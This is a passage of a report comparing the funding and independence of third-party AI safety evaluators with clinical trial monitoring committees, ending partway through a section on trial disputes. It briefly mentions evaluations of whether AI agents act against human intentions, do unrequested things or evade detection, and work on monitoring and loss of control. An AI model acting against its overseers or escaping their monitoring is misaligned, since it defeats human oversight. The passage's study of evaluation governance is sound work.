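# Independence of Third-Party AI Safety Evaluators from the Developers Who Fund Them

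## Who evaluates frontier AI, who pays, and what independence means

Third-party AI safety evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models or examine the safety practices of the companies that build them. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it does things nobody asked it to do. Developers run many of these tests themselves, but an outside evaluator adds specialist knowledge and, in principle, judgement unaffected by an interest in selling the model.

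That principle is under strain because developers usually choose their evaluators, decide what they may look at, and sometimes pay them. Drug companies likewise appoint and pay the outside committees that monitor their clinical trials, and listed companies pay their own auditors. Whether AI evaluators deserve the trust people place in trial committees depends on their funding, access and authority, which vary a good deal between evaluators.

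According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses; other evaluations look at a company's safety procedures. Developers often report the results, with few details of the methods, in a system card, a document they publish alongside a new model. A worrying result can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release. Interpreting the results is harder than getting them, since a model's behaviour in a test may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on judgement, and even a slight bias could change their conclusions.

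People also disagree about whom the work is for. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal safety work, useful "in appropriate contexts" for confirming claims about safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous verification, based on deep access to non-public information, that users, insurers and governments can rely on when they have good reason not to take a company's word. A consultant on friendly terms with the developer could do what the Forum describes, but outsiders who distrust the developer need an evaluator who is less close to it.

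### The main kinds of evaluator

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in 2023. METR measures what AI agents can do, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with some autonomy. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act against human intentions and whether anyone would catch them. Redwood Research, SecureBio and Transluce are also nonprofits. Redwood concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce is a research organisation whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.

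Apollo Research used to belong on that list, and people still put it there. But in January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It made the change because it expected demand for evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised seed money from investors and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It also reserved one board seat, and a second once the board expands, for directors independent of the company and its funders. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

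Other commercial evaluators range from start-ups to large consultancies. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August (CNBC, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic is embedding Faculty staff inside the company.

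Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. These institutes do not always do the testing themselves. In February 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, authorised Scale AI to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's main business was providing training data for AI, and the companies that used its testing could choose whether to share the results with government institutes. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes work by government contractors from work that government leads itself.

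### Where the money comes from

Evaluators live on developer fees, free access to models, philanthropy and public money, often in combination.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn fair compensation, as they would in established industries. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price and refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it takes any staff member with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the crudest incentive, a bonus for a clean result, but they cannot remove the wish to be hired again. Andrew Freedman, whose policy nonprofit Fathom promotes government licensing of evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on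 the big developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Apollo also has a newer product business, but its published rules, which cover grants and investments, do not mention sales of monitoring software to a company whose models it also tests.

Free access is a less visible form of support. Developers normally charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and testing an agent on long tasks uses many tokens. A developer that waives the bill is giving the evaluator something valuable, and can stop doing so. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its scoring of evaluation projects. It counts a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

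METR relies on philanthropy, a little public money and free access to developers' models. On its homepage, METR says of its risk assessments that it "does not accept compensation for this work", and it says elsewhere that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept a benefit in kind from them, which it calls "significant free tokens", and uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR wrote that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

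METR's cash funding comes mostly from donors. The funders it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

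METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR shared the award with the research institute RAND for a joint programme called Canary. RAND (2024) put the total at about $38 million, and *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. The wider group of Audacious funders includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott.

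METR has since grown quickly. Its tax filing for 2024 shows $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over the previous six months. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first records a year's contributions and the second records promises that donors may pay over several years. The Audacious award alone was larger than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, which suggests that big pledges do arrive in stages. METR's funding is clearly growing, though, which weakens the worry that evaluators are too poor to refuse a developer's money. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers employ thousands.

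Public money funds nonprofits as well as the government institutes. METR, for example, has two public sources of funding. Philanthropy also supports groups whose work government institutes use. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose data standard for evaluation results CAISI has adopted.

### What the system cards reveal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, and matches each one to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% (about 353) were internal to the developers. The remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card, came from other organisations.

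Developers also tend to use the same outside evaluators, some of which have received money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. That result is perhaps less damning than it sounds, because few foundations care about AI safety and those that do would naturally support the same few specialists. The concentration shows that a few people could shrink the field with a few decisions, but not that any funder distorted a result.

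The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, as its abstract acknowledges, and the gaps probably matter. Developers write their own system cards, so the map misses any outside test that a developer leaves out. Funders can also be hard to trace. For example, METR lists money from pooled philanthropic funds, which identifies the funds but not the people who paid into them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", for sensitive information, including information about funding and METR's relationships with developers. An outsider therefore cannot assume that a published list is complete, though this is not evidence that METR is hiding an awkward donor.

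The 68% figure also comes from system cards and should not be generalized far beyond them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 developer release reports and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. Counting evaluations also presumably gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert probing. As a partial remedy, *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard checklist for evaluation reports that would include the auditor's identity, its resources and what protected the integrity of the process.

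### Shared funders and staff ties

Critics argue that funding evaluators through philanthropy instead of developer fees also creates conflicts of interest. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funding sources with policy groups that campaign for governments to require evaluations. He argues that these groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Commercial evaluators face the same suspicion. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht says the conflict was "ultimately remedied", but he thinks it reduced political goodwill towards the bill's supporters.

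A second version of the complaint concerns ties between funders and developers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest donors. It supported Apollo Research at its founding, according to the grant record *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on Substack, estimates that Coefficient recommends the recipients of roughly a third of AI safety funding. It adds that Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

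The essay goes too far in claiming that AI safety has no safeguards against such conflicts, since METR restricts donations and Apollo recuses staff. But neither safeguard really addresses a tie like this one. A rule against gifts from developers' employees does not cover a foundation whose co-founder later goes to work for a developer. Such a tie is a conflict of interest, though it does not prove that a result is biased.

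These pressures could bias findings in either direction. A funder close to a developer might prefer reassuring findings, while one that wants regulation might prefer alarming ones. Leicht notes that frightening capability results also attract press attention and can serve a developer's marketing. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Leicht suggests stricter for-profit evaluators that are less attached to a mission and are hired by bodies with no stake in the industry, such as government institutes or civil society groups. That depends on finding customers other than the developers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. Those are practical problems, but a developer cannot cancel a foundation's grant after a bad report. A shared philanthropic funder seems a milder problem than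 a developer's fee for any single evaluation, but a worse one for the field as a whole, because one funder's blind spot or change of mind would affect many evaluators at once.

People, as well as money, move between these organisations. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so evaluators are helping to write the rules for their own profession. Evaluators are also doing this through AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

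### Six questions about independence

Independence depends on more than who pays. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests and to continue their work over time. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and several co-authors work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the subject, but their description matches what the evaluators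 above report. Six questions cover these aspects of independence, and an arrangement can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Who selects the evaluator? A developer that can choose can also shop around, and can decline to invite a critic back. A regulator or a separate body could choose instead.
2. Who pays? This includes free tokens and other business between the two parties as well as fees. It also matters whether payment depends on the result, and who could cut it off.
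3. What can the evaluator see? At one end is the ability to send a finished model questions over the internet; at the other is access to internal systems, documents and staff. Time belongs here too, since an evaluator with a week sees less than one with a month.
4. Who controls the methods and conclusions? The evaluator should be able to choose its tests, follow up on surprises, and write an unwelcome conclusion. A developer may reasonably correct factual errors.
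5. Who controls publication? A developer might hold a narrow right to remove trade secrets or security details, or it might be able to keep the whole report private.
6. What must happen after a bad finding? Possible answers include a delayed release, an obligation to tell the board or a regulator, and nothing at all.

The sixth arguably concerns power rather than independence, since developers could ignore even a fully independent evaluator. It belongs with the others because the consequences of a finding determine how much a developer gains by influencing it. It also draws the strongest criticism. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let development continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Clinical trials differ less than one might expect, since their monitoring committees usually recommend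 a halt rather than order one.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows that an evaluator can be more independent in some respects than in others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. METR took no compensation, so the arrangement was financially independent apart from the free tokens METR received. METR was also largely free to draw its own conclusions, because the companies had no editorial control, although they could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access let METR make a statement about the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

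The arrangement fails on selection, however, because METR could examine only companies that agreed to take part. METR labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments listed on its homepage up to September 2026 as partnerships with a company. The other three, which it carried out with no company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release model weights for anyone to download.

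## How a clinical trial's monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee, or data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results as they accumulate and advise on whether the trial should continue. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. In other trials, the sponsor (the company or other body responsible for the trial) decides whether to have one, so drug companies also have some freedom to avoid outside scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, strongly recommends a committee if participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

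The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes in detail how these committees should work. It is meant to replace guidance from 2006 but is still not in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, except where it cites a regulation. Much of what makes these committees independent is therefore custom, which sponsors follow partly because they want regulators to believe their results.

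Monitoring committees began in government-funded research, mainly in large trials of treatments meant to prevent deaths or heart attacks. In 1967 an advisory group told the US National Heart Institute that somebody had to review results while a trial was still running, to protect its patients. The group also thought that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. Committees became common in drug company trials from the 1990s.

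### Appointment, payment and the charter

The sponsor generally appoints the members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee, a planning group that usually includes the sponsor's representatives. Most members are doctors who know the disease or have experience running trials, and at least one should be a biostatistician. *Raloxifene augmentation in men and women with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Brand, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) describes a small committee of this kind. The trial tested whether raloxifene, a drug that acts on oestrogen receptors, helps people with schizophrenia, and its committee included a statistician, a psychiatrist and a gynaecologist.

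*Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* (Klein, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three doctors, so that the doctors cannot split evenly on an urgent safety question. The statistician normally votes as well, so a committee of three doctors and one statistician could still tie. The paper's better argument is that three doctors are more likely than one to notice when a statistical signal has an ordinary medical explanation.

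Sponsors pay committee members for their work. The FDA accepts this, but it advises that members have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. It also advises against appointing people known to hold strong views on the treatment, since they might not read the data with an open mind. However, the sponsor judges whether its own candidates are independent enough. The most knowledgeable researchers have usually worked with some of the companies in their field, and the FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence could exclude them.

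The committee works under a charter, a written agreement on its duties and procedures. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft it, and the other side then has to agree. It covers:

- the questions the committee will consider and the recommendations it can make
- how often it meets, who may attend, and how many members make a quorum
- which data it will receive, who prepares them, and who else may see them
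- the criteria for recommending that the trial end early
- how the committee handles conflicts of interest, including members who also sit on committees for competing products

Every member should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. If the two sides wrote the rules later, one of them might already know which rules would favour the drug. For the same reason, the committee should not redesign a trial after seeing how each group of patients is doing.

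A sponsor might also be tempted to replace a troublesome member. The FDA therefore recommends that the charter set out how members join and leave, how the committee could be disbanded, and how the FDA would be informed of any such change and the reason for it. The FDA can ask for the charter before the trial starts. These measures make it hard for a sponsor to hide a member's removal, though they do not prevent it.

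### Why the sponsor depends on the committee

Most large drug trials randomly assign patients to two or more groups, called arms. One arm might receive the new drug and another a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff know who is in which arm, because people's expectations can change what they report and how they treat each other. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis in which estimated treatment effects were on average 13% larger in trials with poor or no blinding than in double-blind trials.

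The sponsor normally stays blind as well. A company that knew its drug was narrowly ahead could change which patients it recruited or choose a different method of analysis, even without intending to cheat. A separate statistician therefore prepares the unblinded results, which show how each arm is doing, and gives them only to the committee. The statistician is not a member and does not vote. The FDA considers the trial best protected when the statistician is independent of both the sponsor and the committee and takes no part in discussions about changing the trial's design. It also counts results labelled "A" and "B" as unblinded, because a large difference between two unnamed groups can reveal a lot.

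Blinding makes the sponsor dependent on the committee for safety information. If a trial has 5,000 patients on a drug, 5,000 on a placebo, and 100 deaths so far, the sponsor can count the deaths but does not know whether they are split 50–50 or 65–35 between the two arms. If the patients are elderly and have heart disease, reading individual case reports will not help much, because many of these patients would have had heart attacks anyway. Only a comparison of the two arms can show whether the drug is causing extra deaths.

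A single case of a rare condition, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome, can point to the drug, and the sponsor's own safety staff may well spot it. The committee matters most when a drug makes a common condition somewhat more common.

The sponsor also benefits from not knowing which patients received which treatment. *Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)* (Collins, Fahim and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial by researchers in Australia and New Zealand that compares two intravenous fluids for patients receiving a kidney transplant. In 2018, after reviewing progress in the first 113 patients, the researchers changed the trial's main outcome and raised its target size from 574 patients to 800. Such a change would normally look suspicious, but the researchers did not know which patients had received which fluid, so they could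 not have chosen the new outcome to favour one fluid.

A sponsor could break the blind and look at the results, but doing so would damage the trial it is paying for. That gives the sponsor a practical reason not to interfere with the committee, and this is perhaps a more dependable protection than the rules on members' finances.

The firewall's weak point is that the committee's statistician analyses data the sponsor or its contractor has collected and cleaned. If the data arrive late or incomplete, the committee may miss a danger. Klein and colleagues suggest written deadlines, such as delivery within seven days of the data cutoff for a meeting. Committees can also ask for more data. In 2019, after a request for additional safety data, the BEST-Fluids researchers added to their reports the diagnoses and complications that hospitals had recorded when patients went home.

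### From the closed session to a recommendation

Committees typically meet every three to six months, and more often in riskier trials. Members receive the reports about five to ten days ahead. Many meetings start with an open session, which the sponsor can attend. It covers topics that do not reveal how the arms compare, such as recruitment, dropouts and data quality. The sponsor can also bring news from outside the trial, for example that a similar drug has harmed people elsewhere.

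The sponsor's representatives then leave, and only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis should stay for the closed session. They compare deaths, side effects and usually benefits between the trial groups. The committee needs to see the benefits to judge whether the harms are worth accepting. Afterwards it may meet the sponsor again to deliver its recommendation.

The data monitoring committee (DMC) most often recommends no change. Its written report can then be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed", because anything more might give the sponsor a clue about the results. The committee keeps separate minutes of its open and closed sessions, and the FDA can ask for them once the trial is over, so an outsider may eventually check what the committee knew and when.

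A worried committee has several options short of ending the trial. It can recommend lowering the dose, excluding a group of patients who seem especially vulnerable, or pausing enrolment until it has resolved an uncertainty. It can also advise the sponsor to warn participants about a newly discovered risk and ask whether they still want to take part. When it recommends a change, it should explain why and release only the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. A sponsor deciding whether to abandon an expensive drug, for example, will usually need to see some of the confidential evidence.

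Committee review takes time. The FDA notes that a committee may be impractical, and of little value, in a trial that recruits quickly and follows patients only briefly, because the trial could end before the committee had anything to review. If oversight is still essential, the FDA suggests building in pauses, for example before each dose increase, or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster. Klein and colleagues, however, think a well-run committee can keep up even with first tests in humans, often by email. Most of them work in industry or consulting, and some may have a commercial interest in wider use of committees, but email would at least remove the delay of arranging a meeting.

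### Who can stop a trial

The committee usually cannot stop a trial. The FDA says explicitly that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to discontinue. The international standard for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), likewise defines the committee as a body that the sponsor may establish and that recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)* reproduces this definition.

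In December 2006, Pfizer ended ILLUMINATE, its trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib, on the advice of the trial's monitoring committee. Other sponsors have defied or bypassed their committees.

The FDA recognised in its earlier guidance that sponsors sometimes delegate decisions about a trial's design and conduct to another body, such as a steering committee. Under the charter of the BEST-Fluids trial, for example, the investigators alone decide whether to change the trial or end it early. The steering committee, co-chaired by the lead investigators, receives the monitoring committee's recommendations and decides how to respond. Collins and colleagues describe no obligation for the steering committee to explain itself to anyone else if it refuses a recommendation.

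In the raloxifene trial, by contrast, the sponsor may reject all or part of the committee's advice, but it must then send the advice to the medical ethics board that reviews the trial, with a note explaining why. The committee still has no veto, but the ethics board, which has the authority to act, learns that the experts who have seen the results disagree with the sponsor. This seems clearly better for patients and places little burden on the sponsor beyond the embarrassment of defending a weak decision.

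Both examples come from academic research, where a sponsor usually has less money at stake than a drug company does. A Dutch research funder paid for the raloxifene trial. The University of Queensland sponsors BEST-Fluids. Baxter, which makes both fluids, supplied them but took no part in the trial's design or oversight.

Ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, must approve a trial before it starts and review it while it runs. Only board members independent of the sponsor and the investigator should vote. Under the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's edition of the international standard, a board can also suspend or withdraw its approval, which stops the trial at least at the hospitals it oversees. However, ethics boards generally see only blinded data, so without the monitoring committee's advice they may have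 no reason to do this.

The FDA can also intervene by imposing a clinical hold, which prevents a trial from starting or suspends one under way. Its ability to use this power well depends on what the sponsor tells it. US rules require the sponsor to investigate when a committee's recommendation concerns a possible serious and unexpected side effect. If the sponsor concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the problem, it must report this to the FDA. The FDA also asks sponsors to pass on all other safety-related recommendations, including those about less serious effects, but the law does not require them to do so.

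A sponsor that rejects its committee's advice, as it is free to do, therefore still cannot lawfully ignore the evidence behind it. However, the duty to report depends on the sponsor's own judgement about whether the drug was responsible. In a close case, a company that wants to continue the trial could persuade itself that the pattern was due to chance.

Klein and colleagues say sponsors should avoid overriding the committee's recommendations or trying to influence its discussions. If they mean that sponsors have no right to refuse a recommendation, this conflicts with the FDA's account. The advice is easier to defend as a standard of good conduct, because a sponsor that often refused recommendations would have trouble explaining why it appointed a committee.

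### Stopping boundaries for benefit

Committees look at the results several times, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Statisticians measure the difference between two arms with a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). If a drug has no effect, the z-score will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. A result outside that range is usually called statistically significant, written as p < 0.05.

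The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look. If a drug had no effect, a committee that looked five times and stopped at the first significant result would wrongly find an effect, good or bad, about 14% of the time. Five separate experiments would have a higher false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The rate is lower for five looks at one trial because the data overlap, with each look including all the earlier patients.

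Stopping boundaries solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming method, a widely used version, is especially strict early on. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look number *k* is:

z = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
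| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

With these boundaries, the total chance of a false alarm across all five looks is back to 5%. The first boundary is deliberately so high that a trial will hardly ever cross it, because estimates based on few patients swing widely. The last is only slightly above the ordinary 1.96, so a sponsor gives up very little at the end of the trial in return for the chance to stop early if the drug works remarkably well. Some charters instead use an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% a committee may use up by each stage. The looks then don't have to be equally spaced.

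A committee can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial is very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. The main risk then is abandoning a drug that works.

### Why the boundaries for harm are different

Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Suppose that at its second look at the imaginary trial, the committee sees 100 deaths split 65 to 35, which gives a z-score of about 3. If the 65 deaths are in the placebo arm, the drug appears to save lives, but the trial continues because the result falls short of the 3.23 needed to stop. If the 65 deaths are in the drug arm, the committee could reasonably recommend stopping. Patients who volunteered to test whether a drug works should not have to keep taking it until its harm is certain. A premature claim of benefit could put a useless drug into wide use.

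*Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2013), by Yao, Zhu and colleagues at the drug company Amgen, recommends that sponsors agree on criteria for serious side effects in advance, even in trials with no comparison group. It describes a test that the committee can update after each patient. The sponsor first chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable rate for the side effect. The test then calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one.

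If those rates are 10% and 20%, each patient who has the side effect multiplies the ratio by 20/10, or 2, and each patient who does not multiplies it by 80/90, or about 0.89. Yao and colleagues suggest allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real problem. On the standard approximation, the test then signals danger when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16. Four side effects in the first four patients would be enough, as would seven in the first 20. If the first 14 patients had no side effects, the ratio would drop below 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which is the threshold for judging the rate acceptable.

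These error rates are conventional, but they are arguably the wrong way round for a dangerous side effect, since missing it is worse than a false alarm. Swapping them would lower the danger threshold from 16 to 4.75, and three side effects in the first three patients would cross it. But the committee would then stop more trials of safe drugs. Choosing between these errors is as much a moral decision as a statistical one, which is a good reason to settle it in the charter before anybody knows the results.

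When results cross a boundary, the committee still has to decide what to recommend. A drug might reduce deaths while causing more strokes, and no single z-score combines the two. If a benefit seems to be emerging, the FDA accepts that a committee may want firmer evidence of harm than usual before it recommends stopping. It also suggests that, before ending a trial early for benefit, committees and sponsors consider whether they know enough about safety and how long the benefit lasts, since a shorter trial provides less evidence on both.

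Stopping boundaries set in advance also cover only the dangers that planners foresaw. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, the planners expected a possible increase in breast cancer and wrote specific plans to detect it. A side effect that nobody expected may have no boundary. The BEST-Fluids trial has no formal statistical rules for stopping early. Its committee reviews the safety data about every six months, and up to March 2020 it had recommended each time that the trial continue unchanged. A committee without such rules has more freedom to respond to unexpected results, but outsiders have less to check its decisions against.

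## When trial sponsors and monitoring committees disagreed

Disagreements between a sponsor and its monitoring committee rarely become public, because the committee advises in confidence and the sponsor can reject the advice. But four trials ended in public disputes, which concerned a sponsor's freedom to abandon a trial, the secrecy of interim results, researchers' right to publish, and a committee's ability to go over the sponsor's head. The committee itself openly objected to something the company had done only in the last, AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial. The other three show what sponsors could do regardless of their committees' views.

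### A trial stopped for commercial reasons

The CONVINCE trial compared a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood-pressure drug sold as Covera, with two cheaper drugs, atenolol and hydrochlorothiazide. Researchers designed the study and then sought a company to fund it, according to the Associated Press. The trial began in 1996, enrolled 16,602 people at 661 centres in 15 countries, and was due to run until 2002. In April 2000 its sponsor, G.D. Searle, became part of Pharmacia, which ended the trial later that year, after the sponsor had spent about $50 million on it. Henry Black, who led the study, said the company cited "commercial reasons" without elaborating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Journal Assails Company for Halting Drug Trial* (2003).

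At that point only the monitoring board, not Black or the company, had seen the results, according to HealthDay's *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short* (2003). The press accounts do not record whether the board wanted the trial to continue, but even if it did, it could not have made the company keep paying.

Because the trial ended early, it did not answer its main question, which was whether verapamil was equivalent to the older drugs at preventing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The researchers measured this with a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly these events occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. To show equivalence, the ratio's 95% confidence interval, or range of plausible values, had to lie between 0.86 and 1.16. The published estimate was 1.02, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.18, so the upper limit was 0.02 too high.

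Wellbery's *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease* reports that fewer than a third of the planned events had occurred by then. With three times as many events and the same estimate of 1.02, the confidence interval would have narrowed by a factor of about √3, to roughly 0.94 to 1.11, which would have shown equivalence. But the estimate could have moved, and the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010) leaves open what the full trial would have found. The trial had too little data to settle whether verapamil is equivalent to the other drugs, although Wellbery concludes that it is not.

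Black thought the company had also hurt itself. He told HealthDay that verapamil was within a few events of a statistically significant advantage, and that the company would not have stopped the trial if it had known. This seems too generous to the drug. Patients on verapamil had 18% fewer heart attacks but 15% more strokes, and the combined result was almost exactly even. Proving that an expensive drug works as well as cheap ones might not have been worth two more years of spending to Pharmacia. If Black was right, though, the blinding that protected the trial from bias also kept Pharmacia from learning a result that might have persuaded it to continue, and the board could not have disclosed that result without compromising the trial.

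The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published the incomplete results in 2003 with an editorial by Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie, who accused the company of breaking its promise to the volunteers. The volunteers had accepted the trial's risks partly to advance medical knowledge, and they also lost the free drugs and care it provided. Evans and Pocock had already argued in *Societal responsibilities of clinical trial sponsors* (2001) that a lack of commercial pay-off is not a legitimate reason to stop a trial. Evans worked at the UK's drug regulator at the time.

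The ethical case for finishing a trial is strong, but no charter can make a company continue once it has lost interest, and few people would want to force a bankrupt one to do so. Rennie suggested that doctors might refuse to join such long trials without written assurance that the sponsor would finish them. Such a contract would protect patients better than another promise to respect the committee, particularly if the sponsor had to set the money aside at the start.

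*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, a comparison of trial protocols and consent documents, found that the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason in 55% of its sample. In 19% the sponsor could also review data while the trial was running. Pharmacia made its decision without seeing the results, but a sponsor with both powers can check how its drug is doing and quit if the results disappoint, without meeting any criterion set in advance.

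### Interim results made public

Orexigen Therapeutics, the sponsor of the LIGHT trial, knew more than it should have. It ran the trial to test whether its obesity drug, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. The trial enrolled 8,910 overweight or obese people at increased risk of heart disease and gave them either the drug or a placebo.

The trial's design made it difficult from the beginning to keep interim results secret. *The history of the pharmacotherapy of obesity* recounts that the FDA approved the drug in September 2014, partly on interim results from LIGHT, and required further studies of cardiovascular risk. Some people at the company therefore had to see results from a trial that was meant to continue for years. Those results came from the first 25% of the expected heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and they looked excellent. Orexigen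 made them public in March 2015 in connection with a patent.

The academic researchers who led the trial recommended ending it, and the sponsor agreed, according to *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities*. *Beyond Weight Loss* attributes the decision to the FDA, but the researchers' own published paper gives the first account. The companies announced the end in May 2015. By then the trial had reached its halfway analysis, and the apparent benefit had mostly gone:

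| Period | Patients with an event, placebo | Patients with an event, drug |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 43 | 55 |
| Total at 50% | 102 | 90 |

The first row corresponds to a 41% lower risk on the drug, with a z-score of about 2.5. That would be significant in a single analysis at the end of a trial, but with a quarter of the data in, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for benefit requires a z-score of about 4. By the halfway point, the z-score had fallen to about 0.9. The reversal in the second row could also be due to chance, so the figures do not show that the drug was harmful.

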